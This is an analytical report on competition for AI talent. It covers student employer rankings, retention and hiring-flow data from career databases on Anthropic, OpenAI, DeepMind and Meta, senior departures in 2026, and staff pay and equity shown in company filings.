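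Big technology companies lost some of their appeal to business students later. *2025's Most Attractive Employers For MBAs* (Bleizeffer, 2025) reports that these students ranked Google first in 2022, second in 2024 and fifth in 2025, when three banks took the top places, Apple came fourth and Microsoft came tenth. Few of these students would have gone on to build AI models, so technology companies were losing appeal well beyond AI specialists.

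The decline also looks largely American. In Universum's 2024 ranking across nine large economies, Google came first among IT and engineering students, and the top seven companies for IT students were in the same order as in 2023, Business Insider reported. Google also led the 2025 European ranking, which drew on nearly 65,000 students in six countries, according to France Alumni's *Who are the most attractive employers for young Europeans?* (2025). Interest may still have weakened outside the United States, because a company can keep its rank while the share of students choosing it falls, as happened in the United States.

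### How employees rate the same companies

Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers anonymously, publishes a yearly list of the best places to work in the United States. Employees rate their employers on pay, culture, management and other factors, and Glassdoor ranks the employers using a secret formula based on the quantity, quality and consistency of the reviews. Each list uses reviews from the previous year. The 2026 list, for example, covers reviews from October 2024 to October 2025, according to Glassdoor (2026).

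| List | Google | Apple | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | listed | – | absent | – |
| 2016 | top 10 | 25 | absent | absent | – |
| 2017 | top 10 | 36 | 37 | absent | top 10 |
| 2019 | top 10 | – | 34 | absent | 7 |
| 2020 | 11 | 84 | 21 | absent | – |
| 2026 | 11 | listed | – | – | – |

Google fell out of the top ten in the 2020 list, after a year in which staff at several big technology companies publicly opposed their managers' decisions. It held the same rank in 2026, despite the layoffs in between. Microsoft, which had been missing from the list, climbed to 21st by 2020. The figures for 2016 and 2017 come from Fortune (2016), those for 2015, 2019 and 2020 mostly from Fortune (2019), and Google's 2026 rank from CBS News (2026).

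Apple fell furthest on the list. In 2016 Fortune wrote that Apple always made it, but by 2026 only Google and the consultancy Bain had appeared in all 18 editions, so Apple must have dropped off at least once. Apple was on the list again in 2026, when Nvidia came third overall. TechRepublic's *Best Places to Work in Tech 2026* (2026) reports that the number of technology companies on the list fell from 26 to 24.

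Amazon had never made Glassdoor's list by 2020, though computer science students had ranked it between third and fifth in every survey since 2018. Glassdoor's reviewers were rating their own jobs, whereas the students were judging a famous company from outside. An AI lab trying to hire would learn more from which offers candidates turned down than from either group's opinion.

### Facebook's job offers after Cambridge Analytica

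In March 2018 news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political research firm, had misused the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. About a year later CNBC reported, using figures from former Facebook recruiters, that far more candidates were rejecting job offers from Facebook. Among graduates of top universities, the acceptance rate for full-time jobs had dropped from 85% to between 35% and 55%, with Carnegie Mellon the lowest at 35%, according to TheWrap's *Facebook Struggles to Recruit Top Talent After Scandal-Filled Year (Report)*. Among software engineers it had dropped from about 90% in late 2016 to about 50% in early 2019.

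These would be very large changes. To fill 100 jobs, a company has to make about 118 offers if 85% of candidates accept, and about 286 if 35% do. At the lower rate it can still grow, as Facebook did that year, but it has to interview far more people.

Facebook told TheWrap that the "numbers are totally wrong" and that its acceptance rates at universities were still strong. It pointed to a survey of its interns and to its places in several employer rankings, including seventh in Glassdoor's. It did not immediately explain what was wrong with the figures, according to Business Insider, and the CNBC reporter stood by them. Facebook's rankings are weak evidence against the report, because a company can be rated highly by its own staff and still lose candidates to rivals.

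Even if the figures are right, they don't show how much of the drop the scandal caused. The figure for software engineers starts in late 2016, more than a year before the news broke. The university figure has a better starting point, the 2017–18 academic year, but there is no matching figure for Google or Microsoft. If their acceptance rates also fell, the cause may have been strong competition for engineers across the industry.

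Computer science students' stated preferences changed more slowly. They ranked Facebook fifth in both 2018 and 2019. The share who named it among their five ideal employers fell from 17.3% in 2019 to 13.8% in 2020. Some students may still have liked the idea of working there but chosen another company when they had a real choice.

By October 2021 an unnamed Facebook manager was blaming the company's hiring difficulties on rapid growth. In a leaked memo called "Why Hiring is Hard Right Now", the manager described a "major imbalance between supply and demand" and said the company had reached the limit of what it could recruit at its technical offices. Recruiting News Network (2021) reported that Facebook had particular trouble finding engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area. A company trying to hire thousands of engineers in a tight market will run short even if its reputation is intact.

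### Amazon's difficulty with AI specialists

The best evidence on AI specialists in particular comes from a confidential document about recruitment, written in late 2024 by Amazon's human resources staff for cloud computing, advertising, devices and a new artificial general intelligence team. The staff named location, pay and "Amazon's perceived lag" in generative AI as obstacles to hiring, according to Business Insider's *Amazon has mostly sat out the AI talent war* (2025).

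Amazon sets a fixed salary range for each role. According to the document, this "egalitarian philosophy" left its offers "below par" compared with those of top rivals, and the ranges for several important kinds of job had not risen for years. Amazon's shares also vest mostly in the later years, which makes an offer less attractive to someone who may not stay. Pay was a problem before the AI boom. Brad Porter, who ran robotics, left in 2020 partly because Amazon would not raise his pay range.

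Amazon also required staff to move to a central office or risk losing their jobs, which ruled out specialists who lived elsewhere and didn't want to move. One Amazon recruiter told Business Insider that more candidates had begun turning down offers in 2024 because of the office rules, some of them to take lower-paid remote jobs.

Amazon first replied that it kept adapting its pay and working arrangements to stay competitive. Hours later it called the premise of the story "wrong", without giving specifics, and said that its pay was competitive and that it wanted "missionaries" who cared about inventing useful things for customers. It has since changed at least part of its pay system. Fortune's *Amazon demands proof of productivity from employees, asking for list of accomplishments* (2026) reports that a change in May 2025 gave top performers greater rewards, but people familiar with the company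 told Business Insider that August that there had been no formal update to its pay guidelines. Both accounts could be true if Amazon divided the money differently within the same salary ranges.

The document deserves some weight because its authors were writing for colleagues and had no reason to embarrass Amazon in public. But recruiters who want a bigger budget have a reason to stress the obstacles. The published extracts also give no acceptance rates and don't separate the effect of reputation from that of pay. An engineer who turns Amazon down for a better-paid job at Meta may think equally well of both companies.

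Computer science students surveyed in the spring of 2024 ranked Amazon fourth among the country's employers. But within months, Amazon's own recruiters said the company was struggling to hire people who knew how to build large language models.

### Testing the explanations for the decline

Scandals may explain much of Facebook's decline, but they don't explain the whole group's fall in 2023 and 2024. Even Facebook's worst result is hard to interpret. Its share halved between 2022 and 2023, then partly recovered in 2024, when the survey first listed the company as Meta, its name since October 2021. Some students in 2023 may have passed over "Facebook" because they thought of it as an ageing social network rather than a company that also worked on AI and virtual reality.

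The layoffs that began in 2022 fit the timing much better. The 2022 survey closed in April, before most of the cuts, and the five companies' combined share fell in each of the next two surveys. But individual companies' losses in share did not always match their layoffs. Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts in January 2023 and its share barely moved, while Apple avoided mass layoffs in that period and lost nine points between 2022 and 2024. If layoffs were the main cause, they must have made jobs across the industry look less secure. Lockheed Martin's gain is consistent with that, as is Universum's finding that IT students had become more interested in aerospace and defence.

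Fewer entry-level jobs could have had the same effect. Students may lose interest in a company that seems to have stopped hiring beginners, even though the survey question is about ideal employers and their chances of being hired shouldn't, in principle, affect their answers. In 2025 only 35% of the American students surveyed felt confident of finding a job after graduation, according to Bleizeffer. Layoffs and cuts in graduate hiring happened at around the same time, and the rankings can't be used to separate their effects.

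Office attendance rules probably mattered little to students. Only 4% told Universum in 2025 that they would refuse a job without remote work, and one of its advisers thought that students who had spent part of their degree on closed campuses wanted to meet colleagues in person. The rules may matter much more to an experienced specialist with a house, a family and several offers. In September 2024, Amazon ordered corporate staff to return to the office. The order came too late to explain Amazon's fall in that year's student survey, but it could have put off some of the candidates its recruiters were pursuing.

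### The missing AI labs

The rise of AI labs is the hardest explanation to test, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears in these student results. OpenAI was not among the top 100 employers for computer science students in 2021, when Anthropic was just starting. Neither company was in the top 20 in 2022, the top 14 in 2023 or the top 15 in 2024.

The labs may still have been popular with some students. IBM ranked 15th in 2024 with 7.8%, so one student in 14 could have chosen a lab without it making the top 15. The survey's design may also have put the labs at a disadvantage. CNNMoney reported that, for the 2016 global edition, Universum listed employers according to their presence and recruitment activity in each country, though students could write in others. A lab that rarely recruited on campus might not have been listed, and students are more likely to tick a name than to think of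 one.

Start-ups seemed to be losing their appeal just before the AI boom and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Universum's *World's Most Attractive Employers 2021* (2021) reports that 38% of recruitment and personnel staff at the world's most popular employers were very concerned about competition from start-ups in 2019, but only 16% were by 2021. The survey behind the 2024 ranking closed in April of that year, before the most expensive competition for AI researchers began, so the table cannot show how students responded to it.

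Nvidia's rise comes closest in these rankings to measuring enthusiasm for AI, but it may also have other causes. Many students know Nvidia from the graphics cards in their gaming computers, and its soaring share price made its employees rich.

Glassdoor's list has a similar limitation, because its formula takes account of how many reviews a company gets, which favours large employers. According to Glassdoor's *Best Places to Work 2026* (2026), the company launched its first separate list for technology and AI in January 2026. That list has no earlier edition for comparison, so it cannot show whether AI labs have gained on older companies.

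These surveys don't measure which lab AI researchers would choose. A typical American survey covers about 4,000 computer science students, of whom perhaps only a few will ever train a large model. A company can therefore remain popular with students while specialists leave it. Google led the European student ranking in 2025, and within a year London-based Google DeepMind was losing some of its best-known researchers.

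## Moves between firms in career databases

DeepMind's losses are easier to see in career databases than in student rankings, because the databases record the employers people list on their public profiles. Analysts can use them to count the engineers who went from OpenAI to Anthropic, or the people a lab hired and lost in a year. Most of the widely quoted figures on AI labs come from two databases, one belonging to the venture capital firm SignalFire and the other to Zeki Data.

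### How SignalFire and Zeki collect their data

SignalFire's database, Beacon, covers more than 650 million people and 80 million organisations. SignalFire (2025) compared retention at AI labs using public LinkedIn profiles, where people enter their own jobs and dates. It left out DeepSeek and xAI because they had not operated throughout 2023 and 2024. LinkedIn does not list Meta AI as a separate employer, so the figure for Meta covers the whole company, including advertising sales staff. SignalFire (2026) had the same problem.

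Zeki studies a narrower group. It draws on over 30,000 sources and more than 50 data points about each person, including their research publications, according to CDO Magazine. Its August 2026 analysis, reported by Nolan, covered 20,900 research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff" at ten companies. It left out managers, executives, interns and anyone in a customer-facing or non-technical job.

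That is much closer to the group that trains models, but job titles differ between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic give most of their technical employees the title "member of technical staff". An engineer who works on the ChatGPT app may therefore count, while someone who does similar work at Google under the title "software engineer" may not.

Public profiles can also be out of date. A researcher on garden leave may keep DeepMind on their profile until the new job begins, so the databases probably record recent exits from the London office late. Profiles also seldom give the reason for a move, so the databases usually cannot distinguish a layoff from a resignation, or an engineer who joined when a company bought her start-up from one who applied for the job.

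Both firms have a commercial interest in the subject. SignalFire manages about $3 billion, invests in young AI companies and uses Beacon to help them recruit. Evidence that a young lab can hire the best engineers ahead of Google is good for that business, although SignalFire does not list Anthropic among its notable investments. Zeki, which called itself Zeki Research in 2024, says it provides governments, companies and foundations with information on how talented people move and how to keep them. Zeki Data (2025) says it also uses the data to predict which technology companies will innovate. Reports of large swings in the talent market help advertise that service. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but both databases are proprietary, so outsiders can't check the counts.

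### Who stayed for two years

SignalFire's best-known result is its comparison of two-year retention. The last column of the table converts each figure into a yearly loss, assuming people leave at a steady rate. For example, Meta's two-year retention of 64% is equivalent to losing 20% of its remaining staff each year.

| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent loss per year |
|---|---|---|
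| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 20% |

These people joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Fortune (2025) described the 80% as the rate for employees hired over the last two years, which can't be right, since someone hired six months ago could not yet have stayed for two years. The dates matter because nearly everyone in the comparison took the job before competition for AI researchers became so expensive. Anthropic started in 2021, and its early recruits chose a small lab with no product on sale. People who have joined since it became famous may be less attached to it.

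Anthropic's early intake was also small. If it hired 150 people in that period, 120 of them stayed, and three more departures would have put it level with DeepMind, so the two-point gap between the two labs means little. The gap with OpenAI is harder to dismiss, because closing it would take about 20 more departures from Anthropic.

SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) reports that just over 52% of engineers at the technology companies it studied stayed for four years in 2024, down from nearly 59% in 2015. If engineers leave at a steady rate, about 72% stay for two years. Anthropic and DeepMind retained a larger share than this rough benchmark and OpenAI a somewhat smaller one, though the benchmark covers only engineers and the lab figures cover all employees.

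Meta's 64% is the weakest of the four figures as evidence about AI researchers. It covers the whole company and includes the period of Meta's large layoffs in late 2022 and 2023, when many employees left involuntarily.

SignalFire's 2026 report does not update these rates, but it shows how much the labs' staffing has changed since. At six frontier labs, 9.2% of staff now work in personnel and recruiting, 5.1% in finance and 2.3% in legal jobs, all higher shares than at the big technology companies. A retention rate for all employees therefore covers many people who don't build models.

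In January 2026, SignalFire also advertised an article with the claim that 95% of candidates accept Anthropic's job offers. People don't list rejected offers on LinkedIn, so the number must come from somewhere else, perhaps from Anthropic itself. If true, the rate would be far above the disputed figures for Facebook in 2019 and would be strong evidence of organic recruitment.

### Moves between Anthropic and its rivals

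SignalFire also counted moves between pairs of labs. Eight engineers went from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who went the other way. The ratio with DeepMind was nearly 11:1, also in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire wrote that engineers were "8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse", and Fortune paraphrased the claim. This treats a ratio of moves as a ratio of likelihoods, which is correct only if the two labs are the same size.

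If a lab with 2,000 engineers loses 40 of them to a lab with 500, and 5 move the other way, the directional flow ratio is 8:1. But the large lab has lost 2% of its engineers and the small lab 1%, so the ratio per head is only 2:1. Dividing the ratio of moves (8) by the ratio of sizes (4) gives the same result.

This correction probably matters most for DeepMind, which had far more engineers than Anthropic in the years SignalFire studied. If DeepMind had four times as many, the 11:1 ratio would fall to less than 3:1. SignalFire partly acknowledged the problem by calling Anthropic "the hot new startup" and DeepMind's larger, longer-serving team "ripe for movement", but it still found the scale of the shift striking.

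Correcting for size can also go too far, because a large lab usually has more jobs to offer. If the lab of 2,000 hires 400 people in a year and the lab of 500 hires 100, the large lab has four times as many engineers who might leave, but the small one has only a quarter as many openings for them. If engineers had no preference between the two, about equal numbers would move each way, and a ratio of 8:1 in the small lab's favor would indicate a strong preference for it. If both labs had 400 openings, a ratio of 4:1 would be expected even without a preference. Anthropic was growing very fast and must have had many openings for its size, so some of its advantage came from having jobs to fill. Estimating how much would require the number of people each lab hired.

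A flow ratio based on few moves can change a lot with one more. If 16 engineers move from one firm to another and 2 move the other way, a third moving that way would cut the ratio from 8:1 to about 5:1.

Zeki's newer figures also put Anthropic ahead, though by less. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Money may be one reason Meta came close to Anthropic. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that Meta and Microsoft had been poaching colleagues with cash-heavy offers. They said colleagues were also drawn to OpenAI and Anthropic by shares in companies that had not yet listed on a stock exchange.

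### Growth and the ratio of arrivals to departures

In August 2025 SignalFire compared how many engineers technology companies had hired and lost. Meta had hired about two engineers for each one who left over the previous year, the highest ratio among the big companies, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025). Tesla lost more engineers than it gained. Anthropic and OpenAI were growing faster than Meta, but Semafor cautioned that their small size and short histories made their retention hard to assess.

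An arrivals-to-departures ratio doesn't measure retention, despite Semafor's headline. A company can lose a large share of its engineers every year and still have a good ratio if it hires enough new ones. SignalFire's own list of the companies best at keeping engineers includes Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Meta. The count also covers thousands of ordinary software engineers, and most of the year it describes came before Meta's hiring campaign for AI researchers in summer 2025, so it is weak evidence about that campaign.

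Zeki calculated the same kind of ratio for research and advanced engineering staff, along with how fast the number of these staff had grown.

| Company | People joining for each one leaving | Period of the ratio | Average yearly growth in staff since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | – |
| Google DeepMind | about 12 | April to June 2023 | 27% |
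| Google DeepMind | about 2 | July to September 2026 | 27% |

Anthropic's ratio is almost four times OpenAI's, but some of the difference comes from growth. Suppose two labs each have 100 people and lose 10 of them in a year. If one grows by 10%, it hires 20 people, and its ratio of hires to departures is 2:1. If the other doubles in size, it hires 110, and its ratio is 11:1, even though both lost the same share of their staff.

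A little algebra removes the effect of growth. Call the staff at the start of the year H, the number who leave L and the arrivals-to-departures ratio r. The lab hires r × L people, so its staff grows by (r − 1) × L. If g is that growth as a share of H, then

exit rate = L / H = g / (r − 1).

For Anthropic, with growth of 152% and a ratio of 22, the formula gives 1.52 / 21, or about 7% a year. For OpenAI it gives 0.97 / 4.7, or about 21%. By this estimate, OpenAI was losing people at nearly three times Anthropic's rate. If Anthropic had kept its exit rate but grown only as fast as OpenAI, its ratio would have been about 14. Nearly half the gap between Anthropic's ratio of 22 and OpenAI's 5.7 therefore comes from Anthropic's faster growth.

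These rates compare leavers with the staff at the start of the year. Both labs grew so much that average headcount over the year is a fairer base, which lowers the rates to about 4% and 14%. Fast growth also means many employees are new and have had little time to become dissatisfied.

The bigger weakness is that the ratios are for 2025 alone, while the growth rates are averages since 2022. If Anthropic grew by 200% in 2025 and OpenAI by 60%, their exit rates would be about 10% and 13% respectively, and most of the difference would disappear. However, SignalFire's retention figures, which cover other years and a wider group of staff, also imply that OpenAI lost people faster. Anthropic was therefore probably better at keeping people, though the size of its lead is uncertain.

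The two databases agree much less about the ratios themselves. In its August 2025 summary, SignalFire reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were adding engineers two to three times as fast as they lost them. That is close to Zeki's ratio for Meta but far below its ratio of 22 for Anthropic. The databases count different jobs, and SignalFire's period ended earlier, but these differences probably don't explain so large a gap. With a ratio of 3 and growth of 152%, Anthropic would have lost 76% of its staff in a year, which contradicts SignalFire's own finding that 80% stayed for two years. SignalFire's summary may be loosely worded because it groups three very different companies together.

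OODA Loop noted that SignalFire warned against expecting established companies such as Meta and Google to grow as fast as young ones. The same warning applies to rankings of labs by their ratio of arrivals to departures.

### What changed at DeepMind

DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures fell from about 12:1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2:1 in the third quarter of 2026, when it was still gaining more people than it lost.

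At a ratio of 2:1, the formula makes the exit rate equal to the growth rate. If DeepMind was growing by 10% a year in the summer of 2026, it was also losing 10% of its staff a year. The fall in the ratio alone doesn't prove that people had become more likely to leave, because slower hiring could have caused all of it. A lab that loses 5% of its staff every year has a ratio of 12:1 when it grows by 55% a year and 2:1 when it grows by 5%.

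The choice of quarters may also exaggerate the change. Google merged its other main AI group, Google Brain, with DeepMind in April 2023. Many of Brain's researchers then changed the employer on their profiles to Google DeepMind, and if Zeki counted them as arrivals, the 12:1 ratio is too high. The comparison ends with the third quarter of 2026, which was not over when Zeki compiled its data in August.

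Zeki's regional figures suggest that DeepMind's hiring weakened. DeepMind made 49% of all research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki recorded no sharper fall for any major lab in any region. Anthropic and the French AI company Mistral gained the most.

DeepMind's hiring may have fallen much less than its share of hires. Zeki found that hiring across the sector had grown by 23% a year since 2022. If hiring in this region grew at the same rate, then for every 100 people hired in the first year, about 186 were hired three years later. DeepMind's hires would have gone from 49 to about 35, a drop of 29%, compared with a drop of 62% in its share. The profiles don't show whether candidates were turning DeepMind down or it was offering fewer jobs.

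Among people who left DeepMind in the past year, 19.2% specialised in large language models or in multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text. Among those who joined, the figure was 15.6%. These percentages don't establish the net loss that Zeki reported, because that also depends on how many people joined and left. If two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. Their number would have fallen only if fewer than 1.23 people joined for each one who left. The proportion of DeepMind's staff who work on language models probably did fall. That could still hurt Gemini if the leavers were more experienced than the people who replaced them, which these percentages don't show.

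Zeki also found that DeepMind had become weaker in computer vision and stronger in robotics and machine learning for science. It sometimes competes as much with Nvidia as with other labs for robotics talent. Some of the change in its mix of skills may therefore have been deliberate.

By Zeki's count, 13 of the 29 people named as authors on the 2021 AlphaFold2 paper have left DeepMind. The other 55% were still there after about five years, while SignalFire found that only about 52% of engineers at large technology companies stay for four. SignalFire counted those engineers from the day they joined, and people are more likely to leave soon after joining, so the AlphaFold group should have had better retention than average. Its losses are still not wildly unusual, and the departures drew attention mainly because of who left and where they went.

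In interviews, five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, including low morale and frustration with Google's position in AI. A former engineer said that people who had joined before 2023 expected a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." Hurd noted that the decline coincided with tighter limits on publishing. Five people are too few to show which reason mattered most, but their complaints are consistent with a lab that had hired people to do research and then needed them to build products. Higher pay may not fully make up for that change, at least for people who came to do open-ended science.

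### The senior departures of 2026

John Jumper said on 19 June 2026 that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years, days after Noam Shazeer announced his move to OpenAI (Singh, 2026, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, Reuters). Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel soon followed. DeepMind had once bragged that nobody ever left, according to Fortune (2026).

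Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) described a flurry of departures from DeepMind and other major labs that week, with Google losing the most prominent people.

These moves hardly affect the databases. Jumper's LinkedIn page listed him as a vice-president and engineering fellow, so Zeki may have excluded him as an executive. If Zeki did include him, he counts the same as an engineer who finished a doctorate last year. Three AlphaFold scientists arriving together could be worth far more to Anthropic than three who didn't know each other. Their best-known work is in biology, though, so Anthropic may have gained more in scientific research than in the general ability of its models.

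Google then changed DeepMind's leadership on 5 August. Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind since co-founding it, stepped down as chief executive. He became chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over its daily management and the development of Gemini. He reports to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet.

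In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, their messages to staff, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a way for Hassabis to concentrate on the future of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Hassabis added that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, and had been "for a while". If so, the change mostly made official what was already happening. Google did not lose Hassabis to a rival, and Kavukcuoglu had been at DeepMind for 13 years, so the lab kept much of its leaders' tacit knowledge.

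Google did lose Jeff Dean on the same day, along with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, who joined his start-up, Discovery Loop. But Alphabet became a founding investor and will supply the start-up with computing power, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Pichai also expected the two companies to work together on research into machine-learning systems. Google therefore kept some access to the group's work. It would not have had that access if the four had joined OpenAI, but a career database would show four departures in either case.

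A Google spokesperson told reporters that Hassabis's move and Dean's were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), but Peter J. Liu, a former Google employee, treated them as part of the same decline and predicted that "More talent will be leaving." Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% on the news. Investors may have been reacting to the loss of Dean, to Hassabis's new role or to broader worries about Gemini, since Google's next flagship model was already months late. The fall is therefore a poor estimate of what any one of these people was worth to the company.

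### Counting moves from news reports

Lists of named moves compiled from the news are less reliable than ratios from a private database, though they look more concrete. Their counts can vary widely, as shown by four lists from Keenable, a company whose software automatically compiles reports from web pages. *The talent war runs one way* (2026) found 14 moves between frontier labs from January 2025 to 27 August 2026, while *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) found 50 for the same period. Of the other two lists, which both run to 28 August, *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* (2026) had 27 moves, and a second list titled *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) had 41.

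Even the main conclusion depends on which list is used. In the list of 14 moves, most people go to OpenAI and Anthropic, while in the list of 50, more than half go to Meta. The lists differ in which labs they include and how they treat duplicate or poorly sourced reports. A journalist compiling a list by hand has to make the same choices.

All such lists also favour famous people. An engineer who keeps training runs stable may matter a great deal to a rival but never appear in the news. If one in ten of the 20,900 people in Zeki's count leaves each year, there are about 2,000 departures annually. Many of those people don't go to another frontier lab, but 50 moves in twenty months must still be a small and unrepresentative fraction of the total.

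## What pay records and company filings show

Career databases record where people went but not what their employers paid them. Pay figures come from four kinds of source, which seldom measure the same thing.

### Four kinds of pay record

The most reliable figures are in documents that companies must file by law. An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must publish a prospectus describing its finances, and investors can sue if it contains false statements. British companies, including subsidiaries of foreign ones, file yearly accounts. Both kinds of document combine pay for all employees, so a total for share-based pay covers administrative staff as well as star researchers.

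Visa records are more specific. To hire a foreigner on an H-1B, the usual American visa for skilled workers, an employer must give the Department of Labor the job title, place of work and salary, which the department publishes. Employers face penalties for false statements, so the salaries are fairly trustworthy. But the records cover only people who need a visa, and they leave out shares, which can make up most of an AI researcher's pay.

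Self-reported pay sites such as Levels.fyi include shares because they ask people to enter their whole package. The people who respond may not be typical, and the sites cannot check every entry. Such figures also circulate without a source. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, puts the median package for a senior software engineer at Anthropic at $562,000 a year. It says a junior one gets a salary of $250,000 plus $125,000 in options, but names no source for either figure.

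Press accounts of individual offers are the least reliable evidence on pay. Reporters hear about the largest offers, often from a candidate, recruiter or rival with a reason to exaggerate. The reported total may cover several years and depend on unreported conditions. The reports that Meta offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 are an example.

### What Anthropic's staff own

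Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The offering price was $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Citing an amended filing, Cameron (2026) reports that staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at a fixed price, on average $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. The company had around 5,300 employees on 30 September.

At the listing price, the options were worth about $144 billion (1.8 billion options times the $80.09 difference between the listing and exercise prices) and the other awards about $91 billion. The total, $235 billion, is close to the $232 billion reported in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026). The reported figure comes to about $44 million per employee.

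Few employees are that rich. Cameron cites estimates from Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 held more than $100 million, while Fore cites a CNBC figure of at least 400 holding more than $100 million. If 2,800 of the 5,300 employees held more than $10 million, the median employee probably held not much more than that, about a quarter of the average. Former employees probably own some of the options too, in which case dividing the total by current headcount overstates the average.

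Anthropic granted many of these options when its shares were worth a few dollars, so the $44 million mostly reflects how fast the company grew afterwards rather than a year's pay. The senior engineer's $562,000, if accurate, presumably counts shares at their value when granted, so both figures could describe the same person.

The staff's options and awards amount to about 16% of the company, counting all possible shares, including those that options would create. The $1.5 trillion valuation at the listing price uses the same share count. Cameron gives a valuation of $1.27 trillion at the end of the first day, even though the share price had risen 17% to $97.17. The lower figure seems to leave out about five billion shares, so the two valuations are not comparable.

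Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also shows how much depends on the seven founders. It describes a special share, held by the founders' company, with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. An independent trust elects most of the board. Other employees get shares that carry no economic rights but let them vote on a few limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads these terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and as passing control to the trust once enough founders leave. A series of founder departures would therefore change who controls Anthropic, in addition to the loss of skill and reputation that most companies suffer when a founder quits.

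Staff are still a small cost next to chips. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $6.6 million per employee, slightly less than Nvidia's $7.2 million, but had committed $637 billion to computing, or about $120 million per employee. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Paying staff in shares leaves more cash for computing, at the expense of existing shareholders, who each end up with a smaller part of the company.

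### OpenAI's pay in London

OpenAI has not published a prospectus. It filed for a listing confidentially in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would not go public that year because of concerns about AI safety. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg reported in *OpenAI’s First Half Results* that stock payments to employees were among the company's largest expenses in the first half of 2025.

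The newest figures per employee come from the 2025 accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary, which Ingham (2026) describes in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. The subsidiary had an average of 110 staff. It spent £87.3 million on wages and salaries (about £794,000 per person) and £168 million on share-based pay (about £1.5 million per person). With pensions and other benefits, the average employee cost about £2.3 million.

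Average pay at OpenAI's London subsidiary rose from £1.1 million to more than £2.3 million in a year, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in the Guardian. Total staff costs rose from £60.7 million to £258 million, so the number of staff also roughly doubled.

It is unclear how much of this went to researchers. The London office also employs people in sales, marketing and government affairs, and IT之家 reports that pay varies widely and that AI researchers get the highest packages. The accounts list research and development costs of £117.8 million. If that figure includes share awards, more than half of the staff costs went to people doing other work. A single hire with a very large share award could also noticeably raise the average in an office of 110 people.

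The £1.5 million at OpenAI also cannot be compared with the $44 million at Anthropic. OpenAI's figure is one year's accounting cost for the shares it awarded, while Anthropic's is the market value of all the equity its staff had accumulated and not yet sold or converted.

### Why unlisted shares can beat more cash

Suppose an unlisted lab offers an engineer $2 million in shares, which vest in four equal yearly parts. A larger company offers her $1 million a year in cash for four years. The salaries are the same. The table shows what she would receive each year, in thousands of dollars before tax, if the lab's shares rose by 50% or fell by 30% a year.

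| End of year | Cash offer | Shares rising 50% a year | Shares falling 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 750 | 350 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,125 | 245 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,688 | 172 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 2,531 | 120 |
| Total | 4,000 | 6,094 | 887 |

The grant fixes the number of shares on the first day, so she gains from all the growth that follows. If the shares multiply by x each year, a grant of G is worth

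G/4 × (x + x² + x³ + x⁴)

by the time it has all vested. With these numbers the two offers are equal when the shares grow by about 30% a year. Even at 50%, the cash is ahead for the first two years, so the shares are the better offer only for someone who expects to stay longer than that.

Growth of 50% is more plausible than it sounds. Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion in May 2026 to about $1.5 trillion at listing, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). About $79 billion of that came from selling new shares, so existing shareholders' stakes rose in value by roughly 47% in six months. Growth this fast can't last long, though. Four more years of 50% annual growth would make Anthropic worth $7.6 trillion, far more than Apple at $5.1 trillion.

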